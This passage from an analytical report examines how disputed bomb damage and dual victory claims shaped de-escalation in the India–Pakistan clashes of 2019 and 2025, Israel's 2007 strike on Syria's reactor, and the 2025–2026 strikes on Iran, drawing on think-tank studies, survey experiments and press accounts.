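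Pakistan benefited too, because a visibly deadly raid would have made its own harmless reply look inadequate. Dalton concludes that the crisis eased mainly because both leaderships were "sufficiently satisfied with the status quo". He does not say that disputed damage satisfied them, but the dispute helps explain how both governments could be satisfied with the same events.

*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a report by the London think tank BASIC that draws on interviews, provides some support in the 2025 case. It treats face-saving narratives as one part of the de-escalation, alongside third parties and confidence-building measures.

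### What the timing shows

Unclear damage was common in these clashes, but it did not reliably lead to a halt.

| Moment | Was the damage unclear? | Could both sides claim success? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 1969, after the second Zhenbao battle | Yes | Yes | The island went quiet, but the crisis grew more dangerous until October |
| Early July 1999, Kargil | Not enough to matter, since India was visibly retaking the heights | Only India | Pakistan agreed to withdraw |
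| 30 September 2016, after India's raids | Yes | Yes, since Pakistan denied that Indian troops had crossed | Pakistan announced no reprisal |
| Evening of 26 February 2019 | Yes | Yes | Pakistan attacked the next day |
| 28 February 2019 | Yes | Yes | The air strikes stopped |
| Evening of 7 May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Three more days of fighting |
| Midday on 10 May 2025 | Clearer in Pakistan than in India | Yes | A ceasefire that afternoon |

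Unclear damage was not enough to stop the fighting in 2019 or 2025, even when both sides could claim success. On the evening of 26 February 2019, Pakistan's spokesman was saying that India's bombs had missed. If the public believed him, Pakistan had already won and had little to avenge, but it attacked the next day anyway. On 7 May 2025, Pakistan had a stronger claim to success because it had shot down Indian jets, and it still fought on.

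By the time each clash ended, Pakistan had openly retaliated. It announced its strikes of 27 February 2019 the same day. In 2025 it denied the drone attacks of the first two nights, and the first attack it acknowledged came on the night of 9–10 May. Hours later its director general of military operations was trying to reach his Indian counterpart. The damage was unclear both before and after Pakistan retaliated, so that uncertainty alone cannot explain why the fighting stopped when it did.

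Unclear damage does not seem to have been necessary either. Sharif pulled out of Kargil although nobody outside Pakistan doubted how the battle was going. On 10 May 2025, explosions at Nur Khan air base woke people in Islamabad before the ceasefire. Christopher Clary, writing for the Stimson Center, judges that the damage to Pakistan's bases was too extensive for its government to hide easily, while any damage in India was small enough for Delhi to suppress. This evidence is limited because the detailed satellite pictures came out only after the ceasefire. The fighting did not resume when they appeared, nor did it resume in 2019 when better pictures of the school came out. But restarting a conflict is harder than continuing one, so ambiguity could still have mattered for a few critical days.

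One sequence of events in 2025 fits the idea that clear evidence makes stopping harder. The Washington Post published visual evidence of crashed Indian jets on 9 May, and India carried out its heaviest strikes that night. But the air marshal who directed the strikes said India was responding to relentless drone attacks, and reports of the losses had been circulating since 7 May.

India's account of the Balakot raid survived public doubt because many Indians trusted it, although evidence against it was available. On 27 February 2019, Global Voices' *Tensions mount between Pakistan and India after retaliatory manoeuvres by both nations* already described social media users celebrating both the "success" and the "failure" of the raid. Unclear damage probably helped India stop in 2019, because the strongest evidence against its account was press reports and a few blurry pictures. It is unknown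 whether India would have stopped if the damage had been clear.

### Pressure from outside

American mediation is the most obvious rival explanation. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) examine five crises that they say the United States helped end by mediating.

The timing in 2025 supports this view, at least for Pakistan. On 8 May Vice President J.D. Vance said the war was "fundamentally none of our business". According to a CNN report that Clary relies on, officials had received "alarming intelligence" by the next morning in Washington. Vance phoned Modi at about 9.30 p.m. Indian time to warn him of a high probability of dramatic escalation. India bombed Nur Khan about five and a half hours later, so the call did not restrain India that night.

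Secretary of State Rubio then offered Pakistan's army chief American help in starting "constructive talks". The offer was valuable to Pakistan because India has insisted since 1972 on settling their disputes without third parties. Pakistan started calling the Indian military that morning.

American involvement also made it unclear who had asked for the ceasefire. Clary thinks Rubio may have presented the proposal to Pakistan as an Indian one, which would have been defensible because India was publicly offering to stop if Pakistan did. An Indian journalist close to the Modi government reported that Rubio told India's foreign minister that Pakistan was willing. India replied that any proposal must come through the military hotline, and when the Pakistani general called, India could say that Pakistan had asked. Rubio announced that the two countries would discuss "a broad set of issues at a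 neutral site", and India quickly denied agreeing to either the agenda or the site. Both governments could therefore avoid appearing to have given in. This ambiguity, which satellite images could not have resolved, may have been at least as useful as uncertainty about the damage.

The evidence for outside pressure in 2019 is weaker. The Stimson Center credits quiet mediation with helping to defuse the crisis, but Dalton thinks outsiders mattered less than the calculations of the two countries' leaders. Sameer Lalwani and Emily Tallo wrote in Good Authority that John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, had tacitly approved India's strikes. Washington therefore does not seem to have tried to restrain India at first.

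### Fear of nuclear war

Pakistan convened its National Command Authority on 27 February 2019, the day of its own air strikes. According to a Dawn article that Dalton cites, it was the first publicly announced meeting in the body's 19-year history to end without a press release. The military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". Dawn speculated that the silence was meant to tell Western governments that they were running out of time to intervene. Dalton found no good evidence that the silence had this effect.

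In 2025, news of a planned meeting came out about half an hour before the State Department published its summary of Rubio's call with Pakistan's army chief. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call. The announcement cannot have caused Washington's original alarm, which began the day before. He suggests American intelligence may have seen preparations to launch conventional missiles, or some change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, but the press reports don't give the cause.

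Nuclear weapons help explain why both sides kept the fighting limited. They explain the timing of the 10 May ceasefire less well, because both countries already had them when the fighting began on 7 May. Fear of nuclear war would have to have grown between those dates. It may have, since missiles had landed near Pakistan's army headquarters and Pakistan had fired ballistic missiles in return. However, Clary judges that there was less overt nuclear signalling than in many earlier India–Pakistan crises.

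The clashes of 2019 and 2025 don't show whether fear alone would have made the two governments stop, because when they stopped, both could also present the outcome favorably at home.

### Having done enough

Both governments may instead have stopped because they had achieved their aims. Pakistan's reply in 2019 is the clearest example, since its stated purpose was only to show that Pakistan could hit back.

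Some Indians judged Balakot the same way. During the crisis, the foreign policy analyst Kabir Taneja called the raid mostly "symbolic in nature" and argued that it achieved more as a signal than by destroying "a campsite on a hilltop", Global Voices reported. If most of Modi's voters had agreed with Taneja, clear pictures of the intact school would have made little difference.

This explanation fits the dates best, but it becomes circular if the ceasefire is the only evidence that both sides had achieved their goals. For Pakistan in 2025 there is some independent evidence. On 9 May its spokesman was still promising a response, and the fighting stopped within a day of that response.

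India's reasons are harder to establish. Clary points out that if India had a decisive advantage on 10 May, it could have pressed on. It apparently concluded that further strikes were not worth the cost and danger. Joshua White wrote for Brookings that India should be concerned about its missile reserves for a longer war, but that does not show India was running short that week.

Both governments nevertheless worked hard to hide their losses. Leaders who thought that only striking back mattered would have had less reason to do so. Plausibly, striking back openly gave them a reason to stop, and hiding their losses kept people at home from arguing against stopping. But the governments may also have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to the ceasefire, such as elections or the reputation of their air forces.

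### What experiments show about publics

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same invented crisis and compare their answers. None of the studies below tests disputed bomb damage between nuclear rivals, but several test parts of the argument.

In *Denying the Obvious* (2024), Bloch and McManus tested whether an obviously false denial still reduces the public's desire to retaliate. American respondents read that a foreign navy had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, and that the accused government had either claimed or denied responsibility. The researchers measured support for condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and war, and combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 100.

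| Experiment | Accused country | Respondents | Evidence of guilt | Effect of a denial on support for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Iran | 954 | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | Down by nearly 14 points |
| September 2022 | Qatar | 477 | The same, naming Qatar | A drop about 50 percent larger |
| July 2023 | Iran | 492 | Sailors' accounts, satellite imagery, foreign intelligence and press investigations | A drop less than a quarter the size of the first, and not significant at the usual threshold |

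In the first experiment, support for an air strike was 22 percent lower after a denial, and support for war was 19 percent lower. The researchers estimated that doubt about who was responsible accounted for 32 percent of the overall effect, less concern about America's reputation for 22 percent, and feeling less insulted for 10 percent.

The third experiment suggests that good evidence removes most of the calming effect. This supports the view that a convincing photograph can make it harder for a leader to stop. But respondents saw several kinds of evidence together, so we can't tell how much the satellite imagery contributed. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon asked Americans about an explosion at a NATO base, and found no significant difference between their responses to a Russian denial and to a Russian admission. The calming effect is uncertain even when the evidence is weaker.

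In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) used survey experiments and found that commercial satellite images can shift public opinion, and that they weaken or strengthen the effect of a government's statements depending on what they show. One of their real-world examples is from 2018, when analysts published commercial images of thirteen hidden missile bases in North Korea within months of President Trump declaring that the country was no longer a nuclear threat. India experienced both effects, as images from Balakot contradicted its claims in 2019 and images of Pakistani airbases supported many of them in 2025.

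Leaders can also justify backing down even when the damage is clear. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) reports a 2015 survey experiment in China about an imaginary conflict with Japan. It found that Chinese leaders might reduce public hostility to backing down by threatening economic sanctions instead, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the economic cost of war. American military threats could have the opposite effect. If that is true elsewhere, Rubio's offer of talks was probably a better way to get Pakistan to stop than a threat would have been.

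Pakistani public opinion may help explain why a credible victory claim was not enough to produce a stand-down on the first day. For *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia*, Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui surveyed 1,823 people in the province of Punjab. Respondents preferred escalation to de-escalation after an enemy provocation. They conclude that the public can push a leader towards conflict even if he has made no earlier threat that would be embarrassing to abandon.

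Leaders can also increase this pressure themselves. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, argue that a leader who draws attention to a foreign provocation faces more disapproval if he then fails to act. Their evidence comes from two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, all concerning China. Pakistan drew attention to India's raid on 26 February 2019 by announcing it before India did.

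Opinion polls taken after May 2025 show that the governments' stories held up with the public. The Standard's *Majority of Pakistanis Believe Ceasefire Was Good Decision* reports a poll in which 96 percent of Pakistani respondents said that Pakistan had won, and most supported the ceasefire. In an Indian survey in The Quint, the share of respondents with a lot of trust in the armed forces' capabilities rose from 91.1 percent before the ceasefire to 92.3 percent after it, while the share who felt very safe fell from 67.5 to 63.9 percent. Respondents had presumably made up their minds without knowing how many aircraft either side had lost.

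None of this shows what the leaders were thinking. Modi and the Pakistani generals had intelligence reports that the public never saw, so the doubts that calmed survey respondents may not have affected them. Bloch and McManus argue that concern for reputation and resentment of insults should affect elites at least as much as the public, but they did not survey elites. They also expect a denial to make less difference when the attacker is militarily stronger relative to its target than Iran or Qatar is relative to the United States, because people will then be wary of escalating anyway. The surveys show that ambiguity could have eased public pressure, but not that this pressure, or its absence, determined what the leaders did.

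### When the story falls apart later

In April 2019, Lalwani and Tallo wrote in Good Authority that there might be consequences beyond trouble at the election if India's claim to have shot down an F-16 turned out to be false. Pakistan might conclude that India's air force was weaker than it had seemed and behave more aggressively in the next crisis. India's military would also look less professional if its leaders had knowingly defended a false claim that helped the ruling party in an election.

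Modi's party won the election anyway. Some of the Indian press never gave up the claim, and an undated article in ThePrint still states as fact that the pilot was the first to shoot down an F-16 from a MiG-21. The effect on Pakistan is harder to judge because, although it responded more forcefully in 2025, India had also attacked it more heavily.

Lalwani and Tallo also saw a possible benefit if the experience sobered the Indian government, which might finally fix its slow weapons procurement and the poor coordination between its military services. A false victory can hide such problems from the public and politicians, even if the air force knows about them.

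The air force did change how it presented its strikes. Clary notes that critics had accused it of exaggerating the damage in 2019, and that in 2025 it made a point of releasing satellite images. A military that was disbelieved about one strike has a reason to document the next. It may also have a reason to do more visible damage, so that the images are convincing, although no Indian official has said that this influenced the choice of targets. Either way, a government that has benefited from unclear damage once may be less able to do so again.

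Governments once had more control over when such evidence came out. *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, published by Good Authority, points out that Washington controlled the aerial photographs during the Cuban missile crisis, so it could keep the first days secret during an election campaign.

### Starting higher next time

The larger harm from dual victory claims may come years later. If each side believes its method worked, both have a reason to use more of it in the next crisis.

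After 2019 India and Pakistan did draw opposite lessons. The Stimson Center recounts that in 2020 India's air chief, Bhadauria, said the bombing of Balakot in Pakistan had shown that India could use its air force below the level of conventional war and still control escalation. Kidwai, the retired Pakistani general who credited nuclear weapons with restraining India, concluded that Pakistan could safely hit back harder. He told a workshop in London the same year that Pakistan's policy towards a limited Indian attack was "Quid Pro Quo Plus", meaning a reply somewhat larger than the attack.

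If both governments follow these lessons, each clash should be larger than the last. In 2019 India struck one site, and Pakistan said it had aimed its response at open ground. By the last night of the 2025 fighting, each was attacking the other's airbases. Dalton writes that after Balakot, prominent commentators in both countries agreed that neither should fire missiles at the other. The Pakistani analyst Ejaz Haider called missiles between nuclear powers "a big no". In 2025 India used cruise missiles on the first night, and Pakistan used ballistic missiles on the last.

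BASIC's *Restraint at Risk* also describes a pattern that began with the 2016 raids and was in place by 2019, when the two countries broke with their earlier restraint. It argues that in previous crises, neither side forced the other to choose between a humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation.

The comparison does not prove that the lessons of 2019 caused the larger clash of 2025. The militants at Pahalgam killed tourists, whereas the bomber in 2019 had killed paramilitary police. Both countries had also acquired new weapons since 2019. According to White, writing for Brookings, India's partners had largely stopped asking it to prove Pakistan's involvement in individual attacks, which gave it more freedom to retaliate quickly. The Kargil war of 1999 was also longer and far deadlier than either later clash, so the clashes have not grown steadily. But Bhadauria's and Kidwai's statements were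 public five years before the fighting of 2025, and both sides did roughly what the two men had led people to expect.

Even a larger clash can stay under control. Clary finds that India and Pakistan both calibrated their attacks in 2025. For example, their armies did not fight on the ground outside Kashmir. Each government sometimes surprised the other, but neither escalated much further than it intended. Clary expects their losses in the conflict to make both countries more cautious for a while, but he thinks their crises will probably keep getting worse.

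White is much less reassured, because he thinks both sides improvised a good deal and doubts their later claims to have managed the risks carefully. If he is right, some of the restraint was luck, and officials who mistake that luck for skill could take bigger risks in the next crisis. Bhadauria's confidence after Balakot similarly encouraged the view that India could use its air force again.

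## When the target was a nuclear facility: Syria 2007 and Iran 2025

In September 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in secret. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these were not clashes between nuclear-armed states. They matter here because the attackers wanted to disable an expensive strategic facility, whereas India's strikes in 2019 and 2025 could succeed as punishment alone.

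### Why Israel said nothing in 2007

In early March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission and took about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs showed the inside of a building at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, and North Korean workers at the site. The Mossad concluded that the building was a reactor whose only purpose was to make plutonium for a bomb.

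In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) used interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct what followed. Most of the insider evidence therefore comes from people on the attacking side, some of whom had reason to think well of the plan.

Prime Minister Ehud Olmert first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, later wrote that his agency was sure the site was a reactor but had only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons programme, because it could not find other parts of such a programme. In his memoir, Bush says he told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign nation unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons programme. Bush proposed an ultimatum instead. Olmert thought Syria would stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates.

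Israel went ahead alone, and its planners wanted to keep Syria from retaliating. They considered a wide air attack, a narrow one and a ground raid, and chose the narrow air attack because they expected a smaller operation to provoke less. Psychologists who had profiled President Bashar al-Assad for the Israeli military advised against claiming credit. If Israel kept quiet, Assad would have what Israeli officials called a "zone of denial". He also had his own reasons to stay quiet. Syria had not reported the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, and a public complaint would draw attention to that violation and to his humiliation.

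Shortly after midnight on 6 September, Israeli jets dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building, and Israel said nothing. After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, by contrast, the government released reconnaissance photographs and let the pilots give interviews, the journalist Seymour Hersh recalls in a passage quoted by the Foreign Policy Association. Olmert could have advertised the 2007 success, but he stayed silent even though his popularity had collapsed after the 2006 war in Lebanon.

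Israel also needed other governments to keep quiet. It briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow. In Washington, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who was trying to save nuclear talks with North Korea, successfully argued for honouring Israel's request.

### What Syria said and did

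Syria announced the raid before Israel said anything. Its state news agency reported that Israeli aircraft had entered Syrian airspace, that air defences had driven them off, and that the aircraft had dropped some ammunition in deserted areas without doing damage. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He said Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria's ambassador to the United Nations meanwhile kept insisting that Israel had bombed nothing.

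Unlike Pakistan in 2016, Assad therefore admitted the event, first as an intrusion and later as a strike. He denied only that there had been anything important to hit. Andrew Tabler, a Syria specialist who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that Syrians believed their government. The raid had in fact killed at least ten workers at the site, and perhaps three dozen.

Syria also removed the evidence by clearing the site, and it turned down repeated IAEA requests before letting a few inspectors in for one day in June 2008. They still found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria attributed to Israel's bombs, and later reported finding graphite too.

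The truth came out in stages over more than ten years. *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in a legal database run by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists several of the disclosures.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2007 | Syria reported an Israeli intrusion and no damage |
| 13 September 2007 | The Washington Post reported that North Korea and Syria might be working on a nuclear facility |
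| Late September 2007 | Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building |
| April 2008 | US intelligence officials briefed Congress on the reactor |
| June 2008 | IAEA inspectors visited the cleared site |
| May 2011 | The IAEA judged that the building was very likely a reactor |
| March 2018 | Israel confirmed the strike and released video of it |

When Israel confirmed the strike, it said its jets had "eliminated a nuclear threat", according to WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018). The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* suggests that Israel by then had new reasons to talk: the situation in Syria, the renewed debate about Iran and rivalries between Israeli politicians. Israeli officials said they had kept quiet to let Assad save face and to avoid an escalation, according to JNS's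 *Israel officially confirms 2007 strike destroying Syrian nuclear reactor* (2018).

This is unusually direct evidence of a government leaving its enemy a way out on purpose. Makovsky had published the same explanation six years before the officials gave it in 2018, so they did not invent the motive after the fact. But the evidence only covers Israel's intentions, and Assad never explained his own decision.

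### Would Syria have retaliated anyway?

The Israelis planned for war in case silence did not work. Olmert and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, amended the cabinet resolution by hand to mention the possibility of war, and the command centre where they followed the raid could serve as Olmert's bunker. Barak had wanted to delay the strike so that the army could prepare in the north. CBS News reported that Gadi Eisenkot, who commanded the northern front, said in 2018 that everyone involved knew the strike could start a war.

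But Assad had good reasons to hold back whatever Israel said. He had stayed out of Israel's 2006 war with his ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. The raid had just shown that Israel could blind his air defences, which by the Israeli account fired no missiles. *An Israeli Watershed* (2008), an article in Middle East Quarterly, argued that the strike "called Bashar al-Assad's bluff", since after 2006 he had made Israelis fear a war that he turned out not to want. In April 2007 he had told Turkey's prime minister that he was willing to open secret peace talks with Israel. Indirect talks began in February 2008, five months after the bombing, and according to the Israelis neither side mentioned the strike.

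Syria did not retaliate even after the story leaked and it lost most of its cover. By October 2007 Assad himself had confirmed that Israel had struck a military building, and in April 2008 American officials told Congress that the building was a reactor. This is only weak evidence that Syria's restraint didn't depend on secrecy, because Bush had deliberately waited until the danger of retaliation had faded, and Israel itself stayed silent for another ten years.

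Silence probably made it cheaper for Assad to do nothing. The evidence doesn't show that he would have attacked without it.

Israel could leave the Syrian public and most of the world unsure of the damage because it knew the result itself. The target was a single building, which Israeli commandos had photographed from within a mile that summer. Olmert phoned Bush on the night of the raid to say that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore", and Israeli satellites later showed Syria clearing the site. Israel was the one government that might have attacked again if it had been unsure of the damage.

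### Iran, June 2025

The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria*, a response to Makovsky's article, argued that Israel could not bomb Iran's nuclear programme quietly and leave Iran a zone of denial, because the whole world already knew about the programme.

Israel began bombing nuclear and military targets in Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States struck the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. According to Good Morning America, it used more than 100 aircraft, including seven B-2 stealth bombers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed complete success, saying that Iran's nuclear ambitions were "obliterated". He also offered an assurance, saying that the operation was "intentionally limited", to give Iran a chance to negotiate, and was not about changing its government. *White House Releases Letter Notifying Congress of Iran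 Strikes* (Manes, 2025) reports that the letter also gave limiting the risk of escalation as an aim.

Iran responded by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a Qatari air base that houses American forces. It reportedly warned both Qatar and the United States beforehand, and the missiles caused no casualties, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*. The attack seems to have been largely symbolic, like Pakistan's strikes on open ground in February 2019.

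President Trump brokered a ceasefire on 24 June, and both sides claimed victory. Trump said American bombs had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. Israel could point to wrecked nuclear sites and several dead Iranian leaders, while Iran could point to its missile attack on an American base and its government's survival. As in South Asia in 2025, the two sides mostly based their claims on different events, so Iran could stop fighting even if everyone knew what had happened at Fordow.

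Some American intelligence did not support Trump's claim. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium before the strikes and that the attack had set the programme back by months, not years. According to ABC News (2026), the agency initially concluded that the three sites were not completely destroyed and that much of the material was buried but intact. CIA Director John Ratcliffe countered that newer intelligence showed far more severe damage.

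Both could be partly right. A country can lose its working enrichment plants and still have the uranium that those plants produced.

### Why pictures could not settle it

Just before the war, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that weapons need. The IAEA counts that as enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nearly all of it was gas stored in canisters about the size of scuba tanks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026). Satellite images can show that a tunnel entrance has collapsed, but not how many canisters are behind it.

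The uncertainty was worst at Isfahan, where Iran kept part of the stockpile in tunnels. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, reportedly told Congress that the stores were too deep for even the largest American bunker-busting bomb. The United States therefore hit the tunnel entrances to cut off access to the uranium and did not try to destroy it, so pictures of the damage could not have shown that it was gone.

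Iran had also had time to move some of its enriched uranium. Eight days passed between Israel's first strikes and the American attack on Fordow, which had produced most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran had told the IAEA before the war that it would move nuclear material if attacked, and on 16 June it said it had taken those measures. To know how much uranium had survived, outsiders would have needed to track every canister since 13 June as well as assess the craters.

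| Question | What outsiders could tell | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Do the Natanz and Fordow plants still work? | Imagery over the following months suggested that they were idle | How much uranium inside them survived |
| Is the uranium at Isfahan still there? | American bombs had hit the tunnel entrances, and vehicles were later moving around one of them | What the vehicles were doing |
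| Does Iran have spare centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium? | It could make more than it had installed | How many exist, and where |
| Is there another enrichment plant at Isfahan? | Iran declared one on 12 June 2025, the day before the war | Its exact location, and whether it contains uranium |

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, acknowledges these limits. The agency had seen regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow in commercial satellite images, but it said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of either without visiting the sites. Trucks at a tunnel, for example, might be clearing rubble or removing uranium.

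Inspectors could have answered much of the question, but Iran kept them out. On 2 July 2025 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. By February 2026 inspectors had returned to nearly all of the undamaged facilities but to none of the bombed ones.

Iran said it was refusing because of the danger of another attack. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it called normal inspections "materially impracticable" while threats continued and said that ending the threats would allow more cooperation. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi replied that inspections could not depend on an end to the threats. Iran may also have worried that an accurate list of what had survived would help someone bomb it, though it did not say so in its letters.

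The threat of another attack gave Iran a reason to shut inspectors out. Without inspectors, people who already wanted another attack could argue for it by saying that nobody knew what Iran was doing.

### Did the doubt lead to the war of February 2026?

If leaving the damage unclear created an exit in June 2025, that exit lasted eight months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 in a much larger campaign that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on its first day. Iran fired back across the region, hitting Amazon data centers in the Gulf among other targets.

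Some evidence suggests that unfinished business from June contributed. In December 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu visited Trump in Florida and told him that he was not fully satisfied with the result of the June operation. *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*, by Banco, Slattery and Lubell, attributes this account to two people familiar with the leaders' relationship. By then, American and Israeli officials were discussing another air campaign to hit more missile facilities and keep Iran from being able to build a bomb.

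Netanyahu's remark does not show that his concern was the uranium. *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the same December meeting, Netanyahu asked Trump to approve Israeli strikes on missile sites. Trump publicly set separate conditions for missiles and nuclear work. According to *Trump Threatens New Military Action Against Iran* (Davenport, 2026), he promised to support Israeli strikes if Iran continued with its missiles, and threatened to act "immediately" if it started rebuilding its nuclear programme.

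The surviving uranium mattered more directly in the negotiations. The day before the war, ThePrint reported that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the stockpile was intact, and that Washington wanted Iran to give it up. On 22 February, The Washington Times (2026) quoted Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff warning that Iran was about a week from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The warning would have made little sense if the June strikes had destroyed the stockpile. Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) argued, however, that Iran would now need longer to build a weapon than before June, because its known enrichment plants were probably inoperable and nothing suggested that it was digging up the uranium.

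Western governments mostly thought that the uranium had survived, but were unsure where all of it was and whether Iran could reach it. Better damage assessment would therefore not have removed the reason for a second attack, and might have strengthened it.

American officials still disagreed about the state of the programme three weeks into the war. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said in written testimony that the June strikes had "obliterated" it and that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since. *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that she left this out when she spoke to the Senate. In the official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said that Iran had been trying to recover from "severe damage". Under questioning she stood by the written version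 but added that Iran still intended to rebuild. Ratcliffe told the same hearing that Iran had been continuing its nuclear and missile development, according to Jewish Insider (2026).

The first targets count against a mainly nuclear explanation. Trump's letter to Congress (The White House, 2026) lists missile sites, mine-laying capabilities, air defences and command posts. Grossi said on 2 March that he knew of no strikes on nuclear facilities. The IAEA soon confirmed one at Natanz, but that strike seems to have been meant to block access. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions unconfirmed reports of attacks at Isfahan and elsewhere.

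Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, attributed the choice of targets to the success of the June strikes. In her view, those strikes had largely stopped enrichment and cut Iran off from its buried uranium. But the target list doesn't show whether her explanation is right, because the Isfahan stores were also too deep to bomb, and the attackers might have left them alone even if they were the main worry.

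Reporters who reconstructed the decision found plenty of other causes.

- Iran was rebuilding its missile forces, and Netanyahu told Trump in February that its missiles might one day reach the United States.
- American troops had captured Venezuela's president on 3 January without losing anyone, which made Trump more confident about ambitious operations.
- Huge protests broke out in Iran that month. Security forces killed thousands of people, and Trump had promised to help the protesters.
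- The talks were failing. Trump wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium entirely, and Iran would agree only to a pause.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Israel would attack anyway and that Iran would then hit American forces, so it was better to strike first.
- Intelligence showed that Khamenei and other leaders would be in one place on the morning of 28 February, and this fixed the timing.

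Mazzetti and colleagues spoke to people on all sides of the debate, and their account does not say that doubt about the June damage motivated Trump. Some observers thought he mainly wanted a new government in Tehran. An analyst in Al-Monitor (2026) pointed to his call for Iranians to prepare to take control of their country.

The doubt was probably a background cause. It prolonged the nuclear dispute and gave advocates of war an argument they would have lost if the programme had verifiably ended. Missiles, the weakness of Iran's government and the chance to kill its leader explain the war's timing and targets much better. The uranium also can't be neatly separated from the failed talks, which reportedly covered the fate of the stockpile, as Scientific American noted.

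Trump's claim of victory in June did not restrain him either. In his letter he wrote of the "success" of the June operation but said that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons. In his video on the first day of the war he said that Iran had tried to rebuild. A leader can attack again without retracting his earlier claim of victory by saying that the enemy has repaired the damage. This is easier if nobody can inspect the site.

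### Satisfying the attacker

Syria and Iran each had a version of events that let them save face. The cases differed in what the attackers knew afterward. Israel knew in 2007 that the reactor was gone, whereas no one outside Iran could account for the uranium after June 2025.

Such doubt does not always lead an attacker to strike again immediately. In June 2025 the United States stopped within days of its strikes, although its intelligence officials disagreed about the results. But the doubt remains a reason to attack later, when an opportunity arises or talks break down. Responsible Statecraft similarly warned against mistaking "visible damage for verifiable constraint" in the 2026 campaign.

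The struck side can remove the attacker's reason to strike again only by proving that it lost what the attacker wanted to destroy. That would humiliate its leaders, and if something did survive, admitting it may invite another raid. Syria came closest to giving such proof, probably without meaning to. It cleared the site, which hid the reactor from inspectors but also let Israel see by satellite that Syria was not rebuilding there.

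The way the 2026 war ended suggests that an attacker can stop even when the damage is unresolved. On 10 March the Arms Control Association warned that the United States or Israel might be unwilling to stop while Iran still had near-weapons-grade uranium. Trump had talked of sending troops to seize the uranium. Grossi estimated that slightly more than 200 kilograms lay under Isfahan and was less specific about the rest. American intelligence reportedly believed that Iran could reach the Isfahan store through a small opening.

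Trump wrote to Congress that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April, about three weeks earlier, and declared that the hostilities "have terminated" (Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*). The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* reported that inspectors still could not return to the bombed sites or account for the uranium.

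The stop was fragile. In June 2026 Israel struck a petrochemical plant and targets in Tehran, Iran fired missiles towards Tel Aviv, and further rounds followed the next morning, according to Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026). Those targets do not suggest that the missing uranium caused the flare-up. On 13 November the IAEA told its member states in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant Iran had declared the day before the 2025 war. The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to the Reuters story carried in Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

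## Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf, 2026

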